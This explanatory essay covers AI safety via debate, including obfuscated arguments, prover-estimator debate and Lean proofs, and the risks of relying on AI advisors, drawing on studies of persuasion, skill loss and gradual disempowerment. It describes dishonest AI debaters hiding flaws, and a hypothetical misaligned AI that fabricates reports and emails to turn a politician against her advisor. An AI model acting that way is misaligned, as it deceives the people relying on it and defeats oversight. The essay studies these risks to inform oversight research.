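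"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used a computer program as the judge. The program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest AI won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its claim during the game. Much of the benefit therefore came from holding the liar to one claim.

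### What a limited judge can decide

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Most computer scientists believe that many PSPACE questions cannot be answered by any polynomial-time procedure working alone, although nobody has proved it.

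Irving and colleagues show that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length produces the right answer. Let *H* be the judge's procedure, which returns 1 to accept a claim *q* and 0 to reject it. A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*). If one AI can offer evidence *x*, the judge can confirm any claim for which

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

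meaning that some evidence exists that would convince the judge. This covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two AIs taking turns, the condition becomes

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The first AI has a winning strategy if it can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the second AI replies, turn after turn, until the judge accepts. Each extra turn may let the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE.

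This result depends on AIs with unlimited computing power that play perfectly, and on a judge who follows the procedure without error. Irving and his co-authors call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that Irving's group did not formally analyse the game between the two AIs, so the result does not show that training would lead to perfect play.

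*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a calculation with *s* elementary steps, the judge can decide after reading only about log₂ *s* + 3 bits. One AI writes down the result of every step, and the other gives the address of a step it says is wrong. In a calculation with a million steps, the address takes 20 bits. The judge then reads the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. This finding also assumes all-powerful debaters.

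### One path through a million claims

Suppose someone claims that none of the plots in Alice's housing plan is on land that floods. The plan is divided into 10 regions, each region into 10 districts, and so on for six levels, which makes a million (10⁶) plots. The claims about individual plots are the "leaves" of the argument, the claims at the bottom that a person can check directly. Bob can check one plot but doesn't have time to check a million.

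If one plot does flood, the dishonest AI has to claim that all ten regions are dry. The honest AI knows where the wet plot is and names its region. The dishonest AI must then say that all ten districts in that region are dry, and the honest AI names the district. After six such choices they are arguing about a single plot. Bob looks it up on the flood map and sees that the honest AI is right.

If no plot floods, the honest AI defends the claim and the dishonest one attacks it. Every path the attacker can choose ends at a dry plot, so the honest AI wins again. In both cases, one path is good evidence about the whole tree because a capable opponent chose it.

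Bob still has to read the map correctly and recognize whether the parts make up the whole. If the dishonest AI leaves out an eleventh region, the honest AI will object, and Bob must see that the objection is sound. He also needs to know what counts as flooding, since a plot that floods once a century could be classified either way.

Even rare mistakes by Bob can be serious if a dishonest AI can predict them. Suppose no plot floods and Bob would read the map correctly for 999 plots in every 1,000. He would still misjudge 1,000 of the million plots, and the AI would lead him to one of those. A predictable bias is therefore more dangerous than an occasional random slip.

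Debate can also work when the answer is a sum of many parts. Irving and his co-authors give the example of counting the prime numbers up to a very large number. One AI gives a total for each half of the range, the other says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

### Flaws that neither AI can find

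The honest AI wins the flood debate because it knows where the wet plot is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported what can happen when the honest side lacks such knowledge. They had run debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and had changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. In one tactic, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit.

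They had no remedy for what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Suppose the honest AI has studied thousands of housing plans and can tell that this one must include some land that floods, but not where. If it picks regions at random, with a one in ten chance of being right each time, it must pick correctly six times in a row, so it would find the plot that floods in one debate out of a million. An AI could check a million plots one by one, but some arguments have far more steps than any AI could check.

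Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematical tests prove that it has smaller prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to distrust this argument. The physics examples worried them more, because the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

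An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it contains a mistake but cannot find it. Almost any step the judge checks will be correct. A judge who always believes the critic will reject many sound arguments, and one who always believes the defender will accept obfuscated ones.

This greatly reduces what debate can establish. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. In complexity theory, the limit falls from PSPACE to the class MA, roughly the questions whose answers a checker can confirm from a written proof of manageable length. Much expert knowledge may fall outside this limit. An engineer can have good reason to be 90% sure that a bridge is unsafe without being able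 to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the AI cannot answer reliably, and people cannot always tell a bad split from a good one without working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Writing out the whole argument

The most direct remedy is to make the AI show all its work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate in which one AI writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other AI looks for a mistake, and a person checks only the step it challenges. The honest AI can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

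Obfuscation fails because the dishonest AI must write out every step of its argument. In the flood debate, it has to list all million plots as dry, and the honest AI can check the list until it finds the wet one. In the RSA-2048 case, the dishonest AI would have to rule out the possible factors one by one, and there are far too many to write down.

A more elaborate version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the AI leaves out one study, citing a flaw in its method. The AI must state the probability that a person would agree the flaw exists, say 75%. If the other AI objects, a group of people judge the study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This works efficiently only if small shifts in people's judgments would not change the final answer much.

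Two assumptions look especially demanding. The first is that somebody can write out the full argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. Developers would then have to go back to exploring one path at a time, which brings obfuscation back. The second is that the AIs can predict human judgments very accurately and that those judgments are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

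### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting a claim into parts but no longer require the critic to find the flaw:

1. The *prover* states an answer and splits it into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
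4. They repeat the process on that claim, and a person judges the last one.

Suppose the prover claims that all ten regions are dry, but both AIs know that one of them contains a wet plot and neither knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one region is wet and that each is equally likely to be wet. Each region then has a 90% chance of being dry, but the claim that all ten are dry must be false. The prover has to find a probability that is badly wrong. Whichever region it picks is probably dry, so the 90% estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If neither AI can do better than guess at the next level either, the error there is about one percentage point. The prover's score is proportional to the errors it correctly identifies, so it gains very little from an argument whose flaw it cannot locate.

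In return, the honest prover needs a *stable* way to split its claim into parts. A split has stability *ρ* if, when each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the chance that this changes the conclusion is never more than *ρ* × *ε*. A lower *ρ* therefore means a sturdier argument. If an argument has *d* levels with *q* parts at each, a critic who guesses at random catches a single flaw about once in *q*ᵈ debates, while prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after roughly *ρ*ᵈ debates.

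Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A conclusion based on the majority has a *ρ* of 4, and six levels of such arguments would take about 4,000 debates instead of a million. The claim that no plot floods is less stable, because a single wet region makes it false. Split into ten parts, it has a *ρ* of 10, the worst possible value, so the method has no advantage over guessing. An honest prover that can't find a stable way to split a true claim may lose. The method is designed to make this mistake rather than accept a false claim.

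The prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim it relies on, and the guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each debate. The amount of computation could also be a problem, because the proof's upper limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts each claim is split into. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. Splitting each claim in two reduces it to 64, but the tree then needs 20 levels instead of six to reach a million leaves.

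The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It builds one with a procedure nobody can run, because each step requires the right answers. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is still an open question. A July 2026 revision repairs the main theorem by correcting a mistake in the original definition of stability.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can count on having two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. They show that a single AI can be enough if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong human answers. Their method relies on spot checks. If the AI would have to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the conclusion, a person who checks 500 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false answer. The method also commits the AI to its answers early, so that it cannot change them to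 suit the questions. However, a spot check would almost certainly miss a single false answer in a million.

### Training an AI is easier than informing a citizen

Most of this theory is about training AI. In the original proposal, developers use debates to reward honest answers, and people then ask the trained AI their questions without any debate. In doubly-efficient debate, a second AI still looks for mistakes after training, but no person acts as judge. The developer chooses the judges used during training, and can test them, teach them and combine several opinions. One wrong verdict usually does little harm, because training can still work if honest answers win more often on average.

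Bob, by contrast, has to make up his mind before election day, and nobody can replace him with a better judge. Irving and his co-authors worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and identifying questions that people cannot judge with confidence. A developer can do all of this, but a democracy cannot give less weight to voters who judge badly or drop the questions that divide them.

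Debate also has difficulty with questions that depend on values. The flood debate ends at a fact, but whether Bob should vote for Alice depends partly on how much he cares about lower rents compared with green space. AIs can debate how large each effect would be, but they can't look up how he should weigh them. If a developer trained an AI on the judgments of selected people, its answers to everyone else would reflect those people's priorities. A debate held for Bob alone can use his own priorities, but a neighbour with different ones would have no particular reason to accept the verdict.

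In some disputes, people do not agree even on the smallest claims an argument is broken into. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post argued that the most heated disagreements are between worldviews whose parts support one another. Each side has an assumption it can use to dismiss the other's argument, so splitting the argument further only produces more disputed claims. If Bob distrusts the agency that drew the flood map, he will not believe the map even after following six careful steps to it.

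Even a good debate may teach Bob very little. He sees one wet plot and learns that the claim about flooding is false, but he learns little about the rest of the plan. If the honest AI wins while defending the claim, he has to trust that its opponent would have found any flaw. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also points out that a correct verdict does not determine which true facts the debaters show the judge. Debate therefore seems most useful to citizens for narrower factual questions, such as what a bill says or whether a budget adds up, where people on different sides would accept the same records.

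### When a computer checks the proof

Irving and his co-authors consider a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, full of terms the judge has never seen. The AIs could narrow their disagreement to a single logical step, and the judge might be able to check that step without understanding the terms. But they admit this will leave readers uneasy, because one AI might slip in a flaw that looks logical.

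Mathematicians can now avoid this problem by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them instead of a human judge. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that a small trusted program, called the kernel, checks proofs from untrusted sources. The result doesn't depend on whether the author is a famous mathematician or an AI with bad intentions, or on how persuasive the writing is. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a solution to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result.

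In an extreme example from September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI had found a "singularity" in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest can, in a finite time, reach a point where the equations break down. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that this lets anyone check it by machine without taking the company's word for the mathematics.

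The same article noted that the published result was narrower than OpenAI's announcement suggested. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a precisely written statement, but people still have to read that statement and decide whether it matches the announcement. This takes much less work than checking the proof and leaves much less room for persuasion.

Few public questions allow this kind of check. To prove in Lean that Alice's plan would lower rents, someone would first have to choose a mathematical model of the housing market, and people would then argue about the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and their method, prover-estimator debate, for the less exact parts. This division makes sense because prover-estimator debate handles unstable arguments badly, and a mathematical proof is unstable in that a single bad step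 can ruin it. A computer could check the arithmetic in Alice's budget, but Bob would still have to judge the forecasts behind it and decide what he wants the money to achieve.

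## The case that reliance on AI advisors is itself a danger

Protective advisors and debates are meant to leave the final decision to a person. But some people who take the threat to human judgment seriously expect these tools to increase that threat. They fear that people will stop checking an advisor that is usually right, that institutions will stop listening to people, however well advised, and that even a well-intentioned AI could lead everyone to the wrong moral conclusions.

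### Trust that carries over to questions nobody can check

Suppose an AI wants a busy politician to stop trusting her longtime advisor. According to the essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, it would not need to behave like a salesman. It has already been right about many things she could check. When she ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that the advisor is secretly undermining her. The AI has written a think tank report that says his foreign policy advice has been poor, and some of the angry emails she receives demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for evidence in his favour, it shows her the weakest it can find.

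The argument behind this story has four steps:

1. People come to trust an AI that is usually right about things they can check.
2. Trusting it pays, because people who double-check everything work more slowly and lose out to those who don't.
3. The trust carries over to claims they cannot check.
4. If the AI is wrong or dishonest about one of those claims, they will probably believe it anyway, even if it has no special talent for persuasion.

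The essay describes a hostile AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. But an honest AI that made a serious mistake could mislead the politician in the same way.

The parity argument suggests that a second AI might expose the first. The essay argues that this probably would not be enough, because the second AI would have to be able to notice the lie and have goals that led it to expose it. Even then, the politician might get used to AIs disagreeing, or pick a favourite and trust it more than before. The essay suggests giving AIs with conflicting goals the job of catching each other's lies, and not letting copies of one AI share a large memory across a government.

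*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's record affects people's trust in it. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to defend, using the first four conversations to give it a good or bad record and the fifth to measure how much participants relied on it.

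In one of the four experiments, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer to it. Among students who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% gave in to an AI that had been right four times, and 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Among students who never saw the correct answers, 38% gave in to the reliable AI and 48% to the unreliable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

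So an advisor's good record can lead many people to abandon something they know, at least when the questions are similar and come in one session. Feedback protects people from a bad advisor, which is encouraging for subjects where it exists. Without feedback, students relied on an AI that was always wrong as much as on one that was always right. Their trust started high and fell when they saw mistakes, which suggests that an AI may not have to do much to earn trust.

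### Are AI advisors worse than human experts?

Politicians already rely on engineers, economists and generals whose work they cannot check. These experts are often biased, and some protect their own careers or departments, yet they have not ruined democracies. A biased AI would not obviously do more damage. Developers would also probably restrict what their AI can say about the biggest issues, such as whether AI is safe.

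The reply is that human experts have limited reach, and politicians still do most of the thinking about whether to believe them. Politicians ask what an expert stands to gain and listen to people who disagree. An AI assistant could take over this judgment too, since it might summarise the documents and meetings in which the disagreement came up.

One AI could also advise nearly everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 officials each consult a different human expert, and each expert has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 50 officials get bad advice, and the other 950 can outvote them. If all 1,000 consult the same AI, and it also has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 5% chance that they all get the same bad advice.

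People may also give AI advisors more credit for a good record than they give human ones. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues compared advisors that had been right four times with advisors that had been right only twice. The better record raised an AI's success at changing people's minds from 55% to 90%. Human advisors' success rose from 45% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the human advisors were ordinary participants, who often explained even correct answers badly, so a real expert might gain more from a good record. The history of human experts is most reassuring if officials keep getting advice from several independent sources.

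### Institutions that no longer need people

The politician's problem is that she believes the wrong thing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if their beliefs were accurate and no AI was trying to seize power. In outline, their argument is:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
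2. These systems also serve people because they depend on human work and thought. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work, competition will push out firms and governments that keep relying on people.
4. The systems will then have less reason to give people what they want, and people will have less power to insist.
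5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

Better reasoning tools do little about the loss of bargaining power. Bob could understand Alice's housing plan perfectly and vote accordingly, but a government that lives on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to care what he thinks. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

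AI advisors might even speed up the erosion of human judgment. Each advisor that replaces a human analyst makes an institution a little less dependent on human thought. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to invest less in any skill they think AI will soon take over, which would leave fewer people able to take the work back later. As in Christiano's scenario, rising wealth could hide the change for a time.

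Institutions may not stop listening to people so completely. Democracies rarely ignore retired people, who do little paid work, so votes seem to give people some influence of their own. But those democracies still depend on workers, who have reason to protect retired people because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. If failing institutions slowed that progress, people might have more time to respond. Reasoning tools could then be valuable early on, while people still have enough power to pass laws that protect their influence.

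### A well-meaning AI that is wrong about morality

An AI could also be honest, loyal and mistaken. Suppose one sincerely concludes that wild animals suffer so much that people should clear most of the world's forests. It explains this so well that nearly everyone agrees, and by the time somebody finds the flaw in the argument, the forests are gone. Four assumptions make this kind of mistake possible:

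- People will take their hardest moral questions to AI, because it will be better than they are at so much else.
- Nobody has a reliable way to check the answers.
- Training an AI to be convincing is easier than training it to be right about morality. If developers ask philosophers to rate its arguments, they will get arguments that philosophers find convincing.
- Some of the decisions people make as a result cannot be undone.

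Dai had a similar worry about philosophical errors that nobody can detect, but he imagined an attacker. Here, Bob's protective advisor has no hostile message to look for and may reach the same mistaken conclusion itself.

Neither debate nor formal proof would settle most such questions. Developers could instead penalise an AI whenever it convinced a judge of something provably false, hoping that this would also make it less convincing when it was wrong about morality. Nobody has shown that the training would carry over to moral questions.

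Another approach is to keep AI from giving moral verdicts. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them, even if it is meant to help. The AI could instead set out the considerations and leave the conclusion to Bob, though its choice of considerations could still influence him.

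The argument is weaker if people keep resisting challenges to their moral views as stubbornly as they do now, since a mistake would then spread slowly and leave time for criticism. Refusing AI's help also has a downside. People defended slavery for centuries, and a good advisor might have led some of them to see the mistake sooner. The danger seems greatest where a few similar AI systems advise almost everyone and the decision is irreversible.

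### When deferring to an AI is reasonable

Following a better-informed advisor is often sensible. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and Bob answers 70% correctly. Bob will be right 95% of the time if he always follows the AI, but only about 83% of the time if he goes with his own answer in a random half of their disagreements.

Philosophers call the view that people should let an authority's answer replace their own reasons *preemptionism*. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that this view is very appealing but rejects it for AI. An AI with an excellent record can look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. It may also shape what they read, which makes its errors harder to notice. And if the AI gives no reasons for its answer, users who discard their own reasons have none left to support what they believe.

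Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, under which the AI's answer is one strong reason among others. By default, Bob should follow an AI that has proved itself reliable in the relevant field. He should hold back or think again in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
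- Bob knows something relevant that the AI has plausibly not considered.

Under this rule, the politician should have held back from deferring to her advisor, because a good record on infrastructure is little evidence of loyalty. But in practice, the rule comes close to preemptionism for anyone who fails to notice such a warning sign. Lange thinks the rule would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert. But noticing the signs takes some of the same skills that heavy reliance might weaken. Lange also concludes that few current AI systems would easily qualify for this kind of deference.

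Even a correct answer is less useful without the reasons for it. Suppose an AI correctly advises Bob to vote for Alice, but a week before the election she drops the flood defences from her plan. If Bob never learned why she was the better choice, he can't tell whether she still is. He also can't explain his vote to a neighbour or notice if the AI misunderstood what he wanted.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use the term "Epistemia" for the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. A search engine lists documents and leaves people to decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer, which can hide how much the sources disagree.

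Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. They give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, a loss that does not matter much. Checking a political argument is much closer than navigation to the kind of skill people need for those purposes.

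### What happens to people's skills after they use AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The researchers gave GPT-5 the answers to a series of problems and let some participants ask it for help with them. They then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

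| Task | People analysed | Final problems solved by people who never had AI | Final problems solved after AI help | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 77% | 71% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | −0.42 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid being excluded by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and found a smaller effect.

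People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems than those who had not, by 20% to 11% in the first experiment and 8% to 1% in the reading task. In the second experiment, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, nobody earned more for correct answers, and the test came immediately afterwards. The experiments therefore show a short-term negative effect, but not whether it lasts or grows with daily use.

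Other studies report similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse afterwards, and those who put in more effort themselves improved more. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. It contrasts this with calculators and search engines, which saved time without reducing what students retained. Students who use a calculator still have to work out how to solve the problem.

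*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an observational study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, though something else may have changed at the same time. The review also describes a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people immediately and the researchers detected no later loss of skill. Whether people lose a skill therefore seems to depend on the task and on how they use the AI.

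### Following AI when it is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with very little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems in which the obvious answer is often wrong, and secretly controlled whether an optional chatbot gave correct answers. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The difference between right and wrong AI was large by convention (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had made mistakes. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each answer did not eliminate the pattern.

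An AI advisor can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose an AI and questions that it nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%.

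In another of the experiments, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When people stood to win or lose 10 cents on each answer, they asked the AI somewhat less often and got 17% right. In a later experiment that reminded people of the money before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The effect was about as strong when the advice appeared automatically.

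These experiments show what happens when AI is wrong, but not how often its errors harm people. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models answered most of the film questions correctly much of the time. People who defer to a reliable model will often be right, but they may not notice when they ask a question it can't answer correctly.

### Handing over judgment in real conversations

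Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar behaviour outside the laboratory. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether each could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

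Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages word for word. A few later regretted it and felt that the messages were not really theirs. Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average, which is a problem for developers who train models on user approval.

The researchers could usually identify only the potential for harm, because they could not follow people after a conversation ended. They found signs that a user had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in ways their own values would not support in 0.018%. They detected no case of a user clearly adopting a moral judgment that was not their own. This is mild evidence against the fear that AI already overrides people's values, though such a change would be very hard to see in a single conversation. Among conversations that users had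 rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why.

Reliance may also reinforce itself. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described turning to AI even more when they got stuck, instead of repairing their own understanding. Some felt ashamed of depending on it, and the researchers thought this left them with less reason to stop. Interviews like these can show how dependence develops, but not how common it is.

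### Asking questions instead of giving answers

An AI might do less damage to people's judgment if it made them do more of the thinking. Danry (2023), in *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, explored systems that respond to an argument with questions. If Bob said that Alice's plan would lower rents because she cares about tenants, the AI would ask whether caring about tenants is enough to make a plan work. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) reports that Danry and colleagues found that people spotted flawed logic better when an AI framed its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw.

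Studies of learning give this approach some support. In a high-school maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, unrestricted AI help made students worse at solving problems alone, but a tutor that offered structured support largely removed the harm. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to work.

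Better explanations may sometimes do the same. *Epistemic Transfer* describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises, in which explanations that contrasted one choice with another improved people's independent performance more than one-sided explanations did. Simply arguing with people seems less useful for building skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting ability to recognize it.

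Liu and colleagues doubt that AI that asks questions would solve the deeper problem, because people would still be tempted to get an instant answer. Bob could close the tool that questions him and open one that tells him how to vote. A questioning tool also lacks some of the benefit of a good advisor. Shaw and Nave's participants gained 25 points in accuracy when the chatbot gave them correct answers, and a person with an urgent medical or legal question may reasonably care more about accuracy than about practising their own reasoning.

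## How persuasive AI is, and whether it favours the truth

How much protection people need depends partly on how well AI can persuade them, and some researchers think others exaggerate this. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that chatbots change people's minds in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

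Most experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot, which avoids the problem of getting their attention. To measure that problem, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran advertisements on Meta that invited people to chat with an AI. One version offered $1 for doing so. It reached 8,253 people and led to 102 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. The person wrote two or more in only 73 of these, so fewer than 1% of the people who saw the offer had a real exchange. The researchers estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such exchanges and 57,000 votes. Even this may be too high, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

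They also estimate that each extra vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with an ordinary video advertisement. This comparison depends heavily on a cautious assumption: they count the chatbot's full effect in a survey experiment but only 1% of the video's, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates of how much of that effect would remain in real life. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the video's cost to about $7 a vote.

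Sceptics also doubt that people are easy to fool, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out what this would predict for AI before testing it. If strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, and true claims have more and better evidence behind them, AI should persuade best when it is right. The quality of the evidence would then matter more once anyone can produce arguments with almost no effort.

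Sceptics can also take reassurance from earlier alarms. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used data from millions of Facebook profiles to target voters, and many people feared that personalised messages would let campaigns steer elections. Simon notes that in a very large experiment with AI, personalising the arguments made little difference. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises a similar doubt about AI as a whole, pointing out that advertisers, campaigns and governments have long worked to refine persuasion, so language models might add very little to what these groups can already do.

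Experiments can test whether AI is more persuasive than practised humans once a conversation has begun, but they provide much less evidence about how often such conversations would happen or how much they would change people's views over a year.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with five groups of human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

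The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. In most groups, the best of them could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
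| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

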